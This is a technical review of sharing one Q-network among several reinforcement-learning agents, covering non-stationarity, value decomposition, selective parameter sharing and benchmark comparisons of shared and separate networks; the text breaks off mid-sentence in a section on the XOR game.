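# Sharing One Q-Network Among Several Learning Agents, and When the Shared Policy Fails

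## Background: how several agents learn through one Q-network

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act and learn together in the same environment, such as robots carrying a load, pursuers cornering a target, or players in a repeated game. Each agent needs a function that turns its observations into actions, and that function is now usually a neural network. A designer can give every agent its own network or train all the agents through one set of weights, the adjustable numbers inside a network. The second approach is called parameter sharing.

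Sharing one Q-network is common in cooperative tasks. According to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024), the practice is often simple to implement, may scale better than other methods that centralise training, and can perform well. The drawback is that agents using the same weights cannot change separately, while each learns in an environment that includes the others.

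### Q-learning and the deep Q-network

Take a single agent first. The environment is in some state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r$, and finds itself in a new state $s'$. The quantity $Q(s,a)$ is an estimate of the total future reward from taking $a$ in $s$ and acting well afterwards, with later rewards counting for less by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Q-learning keeps a table of these estimates and corrects one entry after each step:

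$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\Big]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The bracket is the temporal-difference error $\delta$, which is a new estimate that includes the reward just received, minus the old estimate. If the old estimate is 2, the reward is 1, the best value in the next state is 3, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, then the new estimate is 3.7, the error is 1.7, and the entry rises to 2.17. For one agent that observes the whole state, the table is guaranteed to converge to the correct values if the environment's rules stay fixed, the agent keeps exploring, and the learning rate shrinks suitably.

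A table is hopeless when the states are images or long sensor readings. A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces it with a neural network $Q_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. The network takes the state as input and outputs a value for every action. Training minimises the squared temporal-difference error:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(y - Q_\theta(s,a)\big)^2\Big], \qquad y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\theta^-}(s',a')$$

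The Bellman target $y$ depends on the network's own predictions, which can make training unstable. DQN counters this with a target network and a replay buffer. The target network $\theta^-$ is an older copy of the weights that is updated only occasionally, which keeps $y$ fixed between updates. The replay buffer $\mathcal{D}$ stores past transitions, and training samples random batches from it so that successive, nearly identical experiences don't dominate an update. Double DQN, a common variant, reduces overestimation by using the current network to select the next action and the target network to evaluate it. If the agent observes only part of the state, a recurrent network can summarise its history $h$ of observations and actions, and the learned values become $Q_\theta(h,a)$.

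The agent also has to try actions that look inferior. Under ε-greedy exploration it takes a random action with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise the action with the highest value. Softmax exploration makes the probabilities depend on the values themselves:

$$\pi(a\mid s) \;\propto\; e^{\,Q_\theta(s,a)/\tau}$$

Each action's probability is proportional to the term on the right, scaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The temperature $\tau$ sets the amount of randomness. With two actions, the probabilities depend only on $\tau$ and the action-value gap, which is the difference between the actions' estimated values in the same state. A gap of 0.1 gives the better action a probability of about 0.88 at $\tau = 0.05$ and only 0.52 at $\tau = 1$. Under ε-greedy, only the sign of the gap matters, so a tiny correction that reverses the order of the two leading actions shifts $1-\varepsilon$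 of the probability from one to the other. This shift matters little for a lone agent, but it suddenly changes the environment for any neighbouring agents.

### What one agent faces while the others learn

The standard model for several agents is the Markov game. It has a set of states, a set of actions $A_i$ for each agent $i$, a transition function $T(s'\mid s,a_1,\dots,a_N)$ that depends on all agents' actions, and a reward function $r_i$ for each agent. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2019) adds partial observation to this model. Each agent receives only a local observation $o_i$, and its policy depends on its observation history $h_i$.

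In the fully cooperative case, all the rewards are equal, $r_1 = \dots = r_N$, and the game is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The usual example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write its payoffs with two parameters, $D_g$ and $D_r$, each between 0 and 1. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two defectors get 0 each. If one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets $1 + D_g$ and the cooperator gets $-D_r$. When both parameters are above zero, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

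Now look at the game from the side of agent $i$. Write $a_{-i}$ for the actions of all the other agents and $\pi_{-i}$ for their joint policy. If everyone observes the state, the transition function that agent $i$ actually experiences is an average over what the others might do:

$$P_i(s'\mid s,a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\; T(s'\mid s,a_i,a_{-i})$$

Under partial observation the others act on their own histories, so the average has to run over those histories too. The function $T$ never changes. But suppose the other agents update their policies from $\pi^{k}_{-i}$ to $\pi^{k+1}_{-i}$. Subtracting one average from the other gives

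$$P_i^{k+1}(s'\mid s,a_i) - P_i^{k}(s'\mid s,a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \Big[\pi^{k+1}_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s) - \pi^{k}_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\Big]\, T(s'\mid s,a_i,a_{-i})$$

This is generally not zero when the other agents have changed and their actions affect the next state. From one agent's view, the environment then responds differently because the other agents are changing, an effect called non-stationarity. The formula also implies that the absolute change in $P_i$, summed over next states, cannot exceed the total absolute change in the others' action probabilities. The environment therefore changes slowly for agent $i$ if the others' policies change slowly.

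Rewards change in the same way. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with $D_g = D_r = 0.2$ and a partner who cooperates with probability $p$, cooperating earns $p - 0.2(1-p)$ on average. If $p$ falls from 0.9 to 0.1, this average drops from 0.88 to −0.08, although the agent has done nothing differently. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) makes the general point that an agent's expected return can change while both its own policy and the underlying game stay fixed. In other games the best action changes as well. Papoudakis and colleagues use the example of repeated rock-paper-scissors, where a player who favours paper teaches the opponent to play scissors, which gives the first player a reason to change, and so on without end.

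An ordinary Q-learner has no separate term for the other agents. Amato shows that the values it learns still depend on their actions, weighted by how often they took each action in the data. When the other agents are also learning, that data comes from a mix of their past policies. It is still not known which assumptions would make Q-learning converge with several learners, or what it would converge to.

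Some coordination failures would remain even if the values did converge. Suppose two agents do equally well by both going left or both going right, and badly otherwise. Each agent's values for left and right can then be equal, so they don't show which one the partner will pick. This problem doesn't come from sharing weights, so an experiment on sharing needs a comparison with separate learners to rule it out as the cause of a failure.

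### One set of weights or many

Suppose a network without an agent label has $m$ weights and $w$ units in its first hidden layer. The table below compares the designs for $N$ agents. Its last column gives the counts for Weng and Lee's 900 agents and the small network they use, which has 5 inputs, one hidden layer of 96 units and 2 outputs.

| Design | Agent $i$'s action values | Weights | 900 agents |
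|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | $Q_{\theta_i}(h_i,a_i)$ | $Nm$ | 693,000 |
| Full sharing | $Q_\theta(h_i,a_i)$ | $m$ | 770 |
| Full sharing with agent ID | $Q_\theta(h_i,i,a_i)$ | $m + Nw$ | 87,170 |

Weng and Lee's main design is full sharing, and the other two figures are arithmetic on the same network. Target networks double every count.

With separate networks, each agent has its own weights, and only its own loss updates them. With full sharing, all agents use one network and no input identifies the acting agent, so two agents with the same history get the same values. They can still behave differently when their histories differ, or by chance while they explore. The third row adds the agent's number to the input, usually as a "one-hot" vector with a 1 in that agent's position and 0 elsewhere. Each added input brings $w$ new weights, which gives the term $Nw$. *Emergent Coordination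 and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this design. All its agents learn through one Double DQN and one replay buffer of 100,000 transitions, and each observation carries a one-hot label to let roles emerge. Designs in which only some agents share weights, or agents share only some of their weights, count as partial sharing.

In principle, the label removes the restriction on behaviour. Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020) prove in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that one labelled policy can reproduce any collection of individual policies, including the optimal ones. Once each observation carries its agent's number, no two agents ever present the same input, so the single policy can apply the right individual policy to each agent. The proof shows that a sufficiently flexible function can represent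 all these policies, but not that gradient training will find that function.

Training a shared network means minimising the sum of the agents' losses, $\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_i \mathcal{L}_i(\theta)$, and the gradient is a sum too:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i, \qquad g_i = -2\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_i}\big[\delta_i\, \nabla_\theta Q_\theta(h_i,a_i)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_i$ is agent $i$'s part of the data, $\delta_i$ is its temporal-difference error, and the target stays fixed during the step. If all agents contribute equally to a common buffer and we sample from it uniformly, the result is the same sum divided by $N$. With agent labels, the network takes $i$ as an input along with $h_i$, and nothing else changes. *HyperMARL* (Tessera, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) derives a sum of this form for policy-gradient learners, which adjust action probabilities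 directly instead of learning action values. With separate networks there is no sum, because each agent $i$ moves only its own weights $\theta_i$, along its own $g_i$.

### One update, every agent

The sum has a consequence that is easiest to see with a single transition. Suppose agent $i$ contributes one experience and the algorithm takes a small step of size $\eta$. The value that agent $j$ assigns to one of its own actions then changes by approximately

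$$\Delta Q_\theta(h_j,a_j) \approx 2\eta\,\delta_i\; \nabla_\theta Q_\theta(h_i,a_i)\cdot\nabla_\theta Q_\theta(h_j,a_j)$$

With separate networks, this change is zero. With a shared table, it is zero unless both agents use the same entry. In a shared neural network, the two gradients usually overlap even when the situations differ, so agent $i$'s experience also changes agent $j$'s values. If that alters $j$'s policy, it also alters the environment of every agent that interacts with $j$.

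Researchers disagree about whether sharing reduces non-stationarity. Those who expect it to do so point out that separate learners always lag behind one another. An agent notices a teammate's new habit only through its consequences, and when it adapts, the teammate has to adapt in turn. With shared weights, each update reaches every agent in the same step, so there is only one changing policy function to keep up with. Terry and colleagues connect sharing to this problem. They write that most research centralises training because decentralised learning loses convergence guarantees, and they describe full sharing as the most extreme form of centralisation.

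One might instead expect sharing to concentrate non-stationarity. Weng and Lee point out that every agent, whatever its local circumstances, both sends gradients to the network and uses it to make decisions. The network is therefore exposed to the exploration noise and shifting feedback of all the agents, and any resulting error affects all of their decisions.

The difference formula above does not settle the dispute. With sharing, the other agents' policies still change with every update, so the bracketed term is not zero, but they change together. If an agent has four neighbours who all have the same history and act greedily, one small correction to a fully shared network can switch all four neighbours' actions in the same step. With four separate networks, the switches would probably happen at different times. Which is easier to learn from presumably depends on the game. Switching together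 helps when all agents have to match, but it could be the worst case when an agent's reward depends on a steady level of cooperation around it.

### Value decomposition

In cooperative tasks, shared Q-networks are often combined with value decomposition. When a team receives one common reward, an agent that learns alone may credit itself for what a teammate did. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017), or VDN, instead learns a team value as a sum of local values, $Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) \approx \sum_i Q_i(h_i,a_i)$, and computes the temporal-difference error on the sum. After training, each agent keeps only its local part and picks the action with the highest local value. *QMIX* (2018) replaces the sum with a small mixing network that may use the full state during training. Its weights on the local values cannot be negative, so raising a local value never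 lowers the team value, and the agents' separate best choices are also the best joint choice according to the network. Both approximations can fail when an agent's right action depends on what a teammate does at the same moment. The local networks can all have the same weights, and the VDN results were strongest when weight sharing was combined with role information and communication channels. With shared weights, VDN multiplies each agent's gradient term $\nabla_\theta Q_\theta(h_i,a_i)$ by one team error $\delta$ instead of the agent's own $\delta_i$, and QMIX's mixing network also rescales each term. A good result for shared VDN therefore does not separate the effect of sharing from that of decomposition unless the experiment also includes an unshared version.

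### The first comparisons

Policy sharing predates deep learning. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tan (1993) studied hunters chasing randomly moving prey on a grid, using tabular Q-learning with softmax exploration. Each hunter observed the relative position of the nearest prey within its field of view. One experiment compared two hunters that learned separately with two that used and updated a single policy, which therefore received twice as many updates per time step. The hunters with the shared policy converged much faster and reached the same final performance. Tan also let hunters average their policies at intervals or replay each other's successful hunts, and found no conclusive evidence that any of these forms of exchange was better than the others. The task favoured sharing because either hunter could catch the prey alone, so they did not need to take different roles or keep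 up with each other's changes.

Gupta, Egorov and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended the comparison to deep networks. They trained agents with a centralised controller that received every agent's observations, with separate policies, and with a shared policy whose input included the agent's index. The learning algorithm was TRPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how far each step may change the policy. In the pursuit task, eight pursuers on a 16 by 16 grid chased 30 randomly moving evaders and had to surround an evader on four sides to catch it. The other tasks were a continuous version of pursuit with food and poison, and one in which a group of two-legged walkers balanced a package. Shared and separate training both outperformed the centralised controller on all three tasks, though one difference, for recurrent policies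 in the food-and-poison task, was not statistically significant. Gupta et al. preferred sharing because it scaled best.

Gupta and colleagues also ran DQN with a shared network on the pursuit task, where it did clearly worse than shared TRPO. They suspected non-stationarity, because transitions in the replay buffer go out of date as teammates change. Yet earlier in the paper they had listed non-stationarity, and the damage it does to replay, as a disadvantage of training separate policies. Their experiments could not show whether sharing had made the problem better or worse for DQN, because they compared training schemes using only TRPO and reported no DQN run with separate networks on the pursuit task.

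## Shared and separate networks compared on cooperative tasks

Later researchers trained the same learner with shared and with separate networks on the same tasks, and their results conflict. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing*, Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues (2021) found in one set of experiments that separate networks clearly beat a shared one on some tasks and learned almost nothing on others.

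Most of the evidence dates from before 2025 and comes from actor-critic methods, a type of policy-gradient method. There is less evidence on deep Q-learning. In actor-critic methods, the actor outputs action probabilities, and the critic estimates future reward, which gives a baseline for judging whether an action turned out better than expected. Most of these learners train on fresh data and keep no replay buffer, so their results don't show how outdated experience affects a Q-network.

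### Four tasks with opposite results

Christianos and colleagues used A2C, a standard actor-critic algorithm, to compare separate networks, full sharing, full sharing with agent ID, and their own form of partial sharing.

In Blind-particle Spread, a toy problem, each agent should move to the landmark of its own colour, but no agent can see its own colour or anyone else's. It has to learn where to go from the reward, which gives steady feedback. This is easy with separate networks, because each one only has to learn one destination. Full sharing can't work, because agents of different colours can have the same input but need different actions, and the shared policy ends up sending them to a spot between the landmarks. Adding the agent's ID to the input removes this ambiguity. In a harder version, each colour group also has its own kind of observation, as if the groups carried different sensors.

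In the coloured warehouse, robots fetch requested shelves and bring them to a goal. Each robot sees only the 3 by 3 square around it and earns a reward of 1 only when it reaches the goal with a requested shelf of its own colour. The two types of robot also have different sets of actions. Rewards are sparse, so a robot that explores at random needs a long run of lucky moves before it earns anything.

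The third task is level-based foraging, in which agents gather food scattered over a grid. Each agent and food item has a level, and a group can pick up an item only if its members' levels add up to at least the item's level. Agents see the food's levels but not one another's. The last task, MMM2, is a map from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of battles against the built-in opponent of the video game StarCraft II. The learners control seven marines, two marauders and a medivac, which heals the others and does not attack.

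Only MMM2 gives all agents a common reward. In the other tasks each agent receives its own reward, and the scores below are the sums across agents. Each score is the best evaluation score during training, with the standard deviation across runs. The last column shows results for the partial-sharing method, which trains one network per group of similar agents.

| Task | Agents (types) | Separate networks | Full sharing | Full sharing with agent ID | Selective sharing |
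|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles, same sensors | 30 (5) | −401 ± 20 | −1438 ± 68 | −547 ± 30 | −372 ± 7 |
| Particles, different sensors | 30 (5) | −398 ± 24 | −1423 ± 75 | −948 ± 44 | −374 ± 39 |
| Warehouse | 4 (2) | 2.93 ± 2.25 | 0.57 ± 0.28 | 2.42 ± 3.52 | 7.03 ± 3.72 |
| Warehouse | 16 (2) | 0.33 ± 0.15 | 1.03 ± 0.64 | 21.30 ± 15.13 | 32.27 ± 3.16 |
| Foraging | 12 (3) | 0.91 ± 0.05 | 0.83 ± 0.02 | 0.91 ± 0.05 | 0.97 ± 0.03 |
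| MMM2 | 10 (3) | 72.3 ± 15.0 | 128.8 ± 18.4 | 168.4 ± 30.0 | 179.5 ± 7.1 |

On the particle task with different sensors, separate networks score −398 and full sharing with agent ID scores −948, a gap of 550 (closer to zero is better). With the same 30 agents and five colours but identical sensors, the gap is only 146. Most of the drop in score from sharing therefore appears when one network has to read five kinds of input as well as learn five destinations.

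Uneven groups also hurt the shared network. With 30 agents in groups of 2, 2, 2, 15 and 9, and identical sensors, full sharing with agent ID scored −722, while separate networks stayed at −388. Christianos and colleagues do not explain this result. The large groups could dominate the summed gradient, but that would directly hurt only the six agents in the small groups.

The order reverses in the 16-robot warehouse, where separate networks score 0.33 and full sharing with agent ID scores 21.30. The standard deviation for full sharing is 15, so some runs must have scored far higher than others. With four robots, the two designs score about the same. They also tie on foraging, although separate networks needed many more samples to reach the same score. On MMM2, separate networks score lowest, below even the shared network without agent IDs, which can't use an ID to tell a medivac from a marine.

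### Pooled rewards as an explanation

Christianos and colleagues attribute the warehouse result to sparse rewards. A separate network learns only from its own robot's deliveries, while a shared network learns from all the robots' deliveries. Suppose a robot exploring at random makes a delivery in one episode out of 1,000. A separate network would then get its first useful example after about 1,000 episodes, while a network shared by 16 robots would get one after about 60.

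This is plausible, but they ran no experiment to isolate it, and it seems incomplete given their own results. Full sharing without an ID pools the same rewards and scores 1.03. A robot that delivered requested shelves without regard to colour would presumably still be right some of the time, so missing colour information alone may not explain such a low score. The unlabelled network also has to control two types of robot with different actions, which may be why it fails. Selective sharing pools rewards among only eight robots at a time and does better than pooling all 16, so although pooling may well be necessary in this warehouse, more of it is not always better.

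The explanation doesn't apply to MMM2, where all ten units receive the same reward and each separate network therefore already gets every reward. Christianos and colleagues suggest instead that the units need to act alike, for instance by attacking the same target, and that sharing somehow helps to work out which units earned the common reward. They tested neither idea. The shared network does gain observations and actions from all ten units at every step.

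### Pooling the data but not the weights

A better test would keep the networks separate but train each one on every agent's experience. Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht (2020) had already done this in a warehouse without colours, in *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They compared three actor-critic learners: one keeps each agent's data and weights separate, one shares both, and their own method, SEAC, gives each agent its own network but trains it on all agents' data.

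Write $\ell_k(\phi_i)$ for the ordinary actor loss that agent $i$'s weights $\phi_i$ incur on agent $k$'s experience. SEAC then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi_i) = \ell_i(\phi_i) + \lambda \sum_{k \neq i} \frac{\pi(a_k \mid o_k; \phi_i)}{\pi(a_k \mid o_k; \phi_k)}\; \ell_k(\phi_i)$$

The first term is agent $i$'s own experience. The sum adds the other agents' experience, weighted by $\lambda = 1$. The fraction corrects for agent $k$ having chosen its actions with a different policy. If agent $i$ would take an action half as often as agent $k$ did, that example counts half as much. The critic's loss has the same form. Most of the fractions stayed between 0.5 and 1.5 during training, so the agents' policies became similar but not identical.

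With four robots in the 10 by 20 warehouse, separate learners scored 13.75, full sharing 9.53 and SEAC 23.96. Adding the other robots' data to separate networks therefore raised the score by about 10 points, and then merging the networks lowered it by about 14. The order was the same in a smaller warehouse (40.10, 36.79 and 45.11), but the margins were close to the spread between runs. In a sparse-reward pursuit task, where at least two of three predators had to reach the prey together, SEAC scored 1.93 and the other two methods stayed near zero.

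These results support the idea that pooled experience is what helps when rewards are sparse. Robots with separate networks did learn here and beat full sharing, so the 0.33 in the coloured warehouse does not hold for separate networks in general. The 14-point loss is harder to interpret because the shared network in this experiment had no agent ID. The loss may come from requiring all robots to behave alike, from interference during training, or from both.

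The 2020 paper also suggests that separate learners fall behind because they improve at different rates. A robot that learns early takes over most of the deliveries, which leaves its teammates with fewer successes to learn from. In the pursuit task, a skilled predator is no use until another becomes skilled too. Sharing experience keeps the agents at roughly the same skill level. The training curves do show a wide gap between the best and worst separate robots.

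SEAC can replace a shared network only in some tasks because its derivation assumes symmetry, meaning that if two agents swapped places, their rewards would swap too. The particle task breaks this assumption, so a blue agent that trained on a red agent's successes would learn to head for the red landmark.

Christianos and colleagues also built a Q-learning version, in which each agent fills its training batch with equal shares from every agent's replay buffer. The batch size stays the same, so the source of the data changes but the amount each network processes does not. Sharing data this way significantly raised returns on a foraging task. On a warehouse task, it reduced the variation between runs but left the average return about the same. The test covered one task of each kind, with five runs per learner, and the effect was weaker than for actor-critic.

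### A larger shared network did not help

Pooled experience doesn't explain why the labelled shared network failed on particles. The most obvious explanation is that the network was too small, since it had to hold as many behaviours as there were colours. Christianos and colleagues tested this on the version with different sensors, using ten agents and between one and eight colours. The standard network had two layers of 128 units, about 18,000 weights. Its performance fell sharply as colours were added and was already clearly worse with three.

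They then widened the network as the number of colours increased, up to 401 units per layer for eight colours. The wider network still failed, even though it had roughly as many weights in total as one standard network per colour, which would have been plenty to solve the task separately.

The widened network's failure rules out a simple shortage of weights. The network was probably flexible enough for Terry and colleagues' proof to apply, but training did not find the solution. Christianos and colleagues conjecture that the agents interfere with one another, with updates for one colour undoing part of what another colour needs. They inferred this from the failure and did not measure it directly by comparing the agents' gradients. Other causes are possible, since they widened the network without making it deeper, and a different way of feeding in the ID might have worked better.

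### Sharing only among similar agents

If agents with the same job help one another and agents with different jobs interfere, the natural remedy is to share within groups. The difficulty is that nobody may know the groups in advance. Selective parameter sharing finds them before reinforcement learning starts:

1. All agents take random actions for a while. The algorithm stores each agent's number, observation, action, reward and next observation.
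2. An encoder network receives only the agent's number $i$ and outputs a probability distribution over short vectors $z$ with five entries. A decoder network receives a sample of $z$ together with the agent's observation and action, and predicts the reward and the next observation.
3. The k-means algorithm, which sorts points into a chosen number of clusters, groups the agents by the centres of their distributions.
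4. Each cluster gets one network. Its members act and learn through that network for the rest of training.

Step 2 does the real work. The observation and action go straight to the decoder, so $z$ has nothing left to carry except what is peculiar to the agent. Two agents whose actions lead to the same rewards and observations can have the same $z$. If red and blue agents earn different rewards in the same place, the decoder can predict both only if their vectors differ. The training objective is that of a variational autoencoder, a standard model for learning compact codes:

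$$\max_{\theta,u}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim q_\theta(z\mid i)}\Big[\log p_u(r_t \mid o_{t+1}, o_t, a_t, z) + \log p_u(o_{t+1}\mid o_t,a_t,z)\Big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\theta(z\mid i)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Here $q_\theta$ is the encoder and $p_u$ the decoder. The bracket rewards accurate predictions. The last term penalises codes far from a fixed reference distribution $p(z)$, which discourages the encoder from giving agents needlessly different codes. This stage needs orders of magnitude less data than the reinforcement learning that follows, and the same data can be reused to train the policies.

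The clusters matched the true agent types in every environment and every run, even though no observation contained the colours. Selective sharing had the highest mean score on 11 of the 12 tasks. On the other, a particle task with 15 agents, separate networks led by two points, far less than the spread. Selective sharing's lead over separate networks was also within the spread on many particle tasks, so the clear gains are in the warehouse and on MMM2.

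Someone still has to choose the number of clusters. In a warehouse with nine robots and three colours, using too few clusters lowered returns, but using too many did little harm. In all the tested environments, a standard index of cluster separation gave the same number an expert would have picked.

Christianos and colleagues describe two limits of their grouping method. It relies on data from before the agents have learned anything, so it can miss differences that emerge only late in an episode, such as when agents first do the same job and then split up. Repeating the grouping during training might fix this. Agents that have identical abilities and rewards but ought to take different roles would be harder to handle. The encoder cannot distinguish them and puts them in one cluster, although in some games identical policies are provably worse than different ones.

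### Q-learners with and without sharing

An early comparison of shared and separate networks in deep Q-learning used a riddle about prisoners. Each day a warden picks one prisoner at random and takes him to a room with a light switch. The prisoner can see the switch, flip it, and announce that everyone has visited the room. If he is right, all the prisoners go free, and if he is wrong, they all die. The switch is their only means of communication, so they need a common convention for what it means.

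Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained recurrent deep Q-learners on this riddle, with the replay buffer turned off to avoid training on outdated experience. Each learner estimated values for both its actions and its messages. One version used separate networks, and the other used full sharing with agent ID. With three prisoners, both versions found an optimal strategy within 5,000 episodes, and the shared network got there faster. With four prisoners, the separate networks did no better than a baseline that could not communicate.

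Sharing has an advantage in this task because a message is useful only if the sender uses it and the reader understands it, and every prisoner has to be able to do both. Separate networks have to arrive at matching conventions independently, whereas an update to a shared network can change what "on" means for senders and readers at the same time. Foerster and colleagues also tested a method that passes gradients through the messages from reader to sender, and sharing sped that up too. But its agents train one another directly even when their weights are separate, so this result is weaker evidence about ordinary Q-learning. Even with a shared network, the ordinary Q-learners failed on two further games about handwritten digits.

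*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) reports a much broader test. It covers nine algorithms on 25 common-reward tasks, both with separate networks and with full sharing plus agent ID. Three of the algorithms are deep Q-learners: VDN, QMIX and independent Q-learning (IQL), in which every agent runs DQN on its own history. The table gives a selection of their best returns, averaged over five runs, with sharing first and separate networks second.

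| Task | Agents | IQL | VDN | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, MMM2 | 10 | 13.69 / 10.86 | 18.49 / 16.20 | 18.40 / 12.27 |
| StarCraft, three units against five | 3 | 21.15 / 11.80 | 19.03 / 14.42 | 16.04 / 15.13 |
| Foraging, 10 by 10 grid | 3 | 0.93 / 0.54 | 0.84 / 0.39 | 0.84 / 0.22 |
| Speaker and listener | 2 | −18.36 / −18.61 | −15.95 / −15.47 | −11.56 / −11.59 |
| Warehouse, smallest grid | 4 | 0.72 / 0.44 | 0.80 / 0.34 | 0.30 / 0.16 |

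Six of the 25 tasks are simple matrix games. In 17 of the other 19, sharing gave each of the three Q-learners a higher mean. Many of the margins are small, and Papoudakis and colleagues note that the differences in the averages over all algorithms and tasks do not look statistically significant. But on MMM2 and on the foraging task in the table, the 95% confidence intervals for shared and separate networks do not overlap for any of the three Q-learners. Across the benchmark, sharing tended to help most where rewards were sparse.

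Because the benchmark also ran VDN without sharing, its results can be used to separate the effect of sharing from that of value decomposition. On MMM2, decomposition mattered more. With separate networks, switching from IQL to VDN gained 5.3 points, while sharing the network in IQL gained 2.8. On the foraging task, sharing mattered more, raising IQL from 0.54 to 0.93, while VDN with separate networks scored only 0.39.

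Sharing a network made almost no difference to the Q-learners on the speaker-listener task, even though the two agents have entirely different roles. The speaker sees the target but can only send a signal, while the listener can move but can't see the target. So different roles alone aren't enough to make a shared network fail, though having more than two might be. The benchmark's tasks may also favour sharing, because none resembles the particle task, where five groups of agents each have their own destination and sensors.

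In the warehouse, all three Q-learners barely learned with either shared or separate networks. The task was solvable, since a shared policy-gradient learner, MAPPO, reached 49.42 with ten times as many training steps. Pooling four robots' experience in one network was therefore not enough for deep Q-learning to make much progress here. This isn't a clean test of the pooled-reward explanation, because with a common reward even separate learners receive every reward.

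The StarCraft results in *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zawalski, Michalewski and colleagues, 2021), an actor-critic study, mostly match the benchmark's. Separate networks did considerably worse than a shared one, with rare exceptions among the easiest battles. Adding the agent's ID helped only slightly. StarCraft observations may already contain much of what a unit needs to know about its role, which would explain why the ID matters much less here than in the particle tasks.

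### Newer comparisons

Many of these results come from StarCraft and may not hold on other tasks. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) extends Papoudakis and colleagues' code to more cooperative tasks, some with images as observations, and evaluates 11 algorithms. On these tasks, many algorithms that lead on StarCraft and simulated football did worse than standard methods. The paper compares algorithms, not shared and separate networks, but a sharing result from StarCraft could also fail to transfer.

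Hu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compare the sharing designs directly, using MAPPO. They also define five ways agents can differ: what they observe, how the world changes their own state, how they change the rest of the world, their rewards, and their policies. Agents in the original particle task differ only in their rewards. In the harder version they also differ in what they observe, and in the coloured warehouse they differ in rewards and actions.

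Their method, HetDPS, follows the suggestion to repeat the grouping. At regular intervals, it learns to predict each agent's transitions from recent training data and computes the distances between agents. It then clusters the agents again and matches new clusters to old ones so that the weights carry over. On four coloured particle tasks and four StarCraft battles, HetDPS did as well as or better than separate networks, full sharing with and without ID, selective sharing and three other methods. On MMM2, the measured distances matched the unit types. On MMM, an easier battle with the same mix of units, the agents moved towards a common policy instead.

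Hu and colleagues also report that agents with identical abilities came to differ through their interactions and divided up the work. They credit this division of roles for HetDPS's advantage over full sharing on such tasks. If they are right, a designer can't choose between the designs from the agents' specifications alone.

*CocoRNA* (2026) divides the design of an RNA molecule among several agents, either by position in the sequence or by type of structure. One shared policy did slightly worse than independent policies, with six runs for each experiment. The proposed reason is that the agents face different sub-tasks but must all use the same function. *PowerMarketJax* (2026) also trains its learners, including one with Q-networks, with both shared and independent policies, but it is not a cooperative test because each agent pursues its own profit in an electricity market.

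### The cost of separate networks

Separate networks need more computation, but estimates of how much more vary widely. In 2021, Christianos and colleagues found that with 30 particles, a training step took little more than half as long with selective sharing as with separate networks. With 200 particles, they could not run separate networks. Two hundred networks of about 18,000 weights each have about 3.6 million weights in total, which take up little memory, so the obstacle was presumably the time needed to update them.

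Other measurements show a much smaller difference in speed. Papoudakis and colleagues, with at most ten agents, needed only slightly more processor time without sharing. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, separate networks trained at 95% of the speed of full sharing, and selective sharing at 99%. Their own method trained at only 71% because it keeps measuring and regrouping the agents. The simulators probably explain part of the disagreement, since a few extra small networks add little to the total time if most of it goes into running StarCraft. SEAC's timings are consistent with this. Training on every agent's data took 3.9% longer than training independent learners in one foraging task, but only 0.4% longer in StarCraft.

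The number of samples needed is often more important. In the 2020 warehouse experiments with $N$ robots, SEAC's returns began to rise after roughly $1/N$ of the steps that independent learners needed. The $N$ networks shared no weights, but each had to process all the data.

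## A game that rewards different actions

Full sharing failed on Blind-particle Spread because agents with the same observations needed different actions. The XOR game in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) reduces this conflict to two agents with one move each. Each agent picks action 1 or action 2 without observing anything, and both receive a reward of 1 if their actions differ and 0 if they match. Two agents with separate policies can earn the reward every time if one always plays 1 and the other always plays 2.

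### The limit on a shared policy

Under full sharing, both agents play action 1 with the same probability. Call it $\alpha$, which in this section no longer stands for the learning rate. The agents draw their actions independently, so their expected reward is

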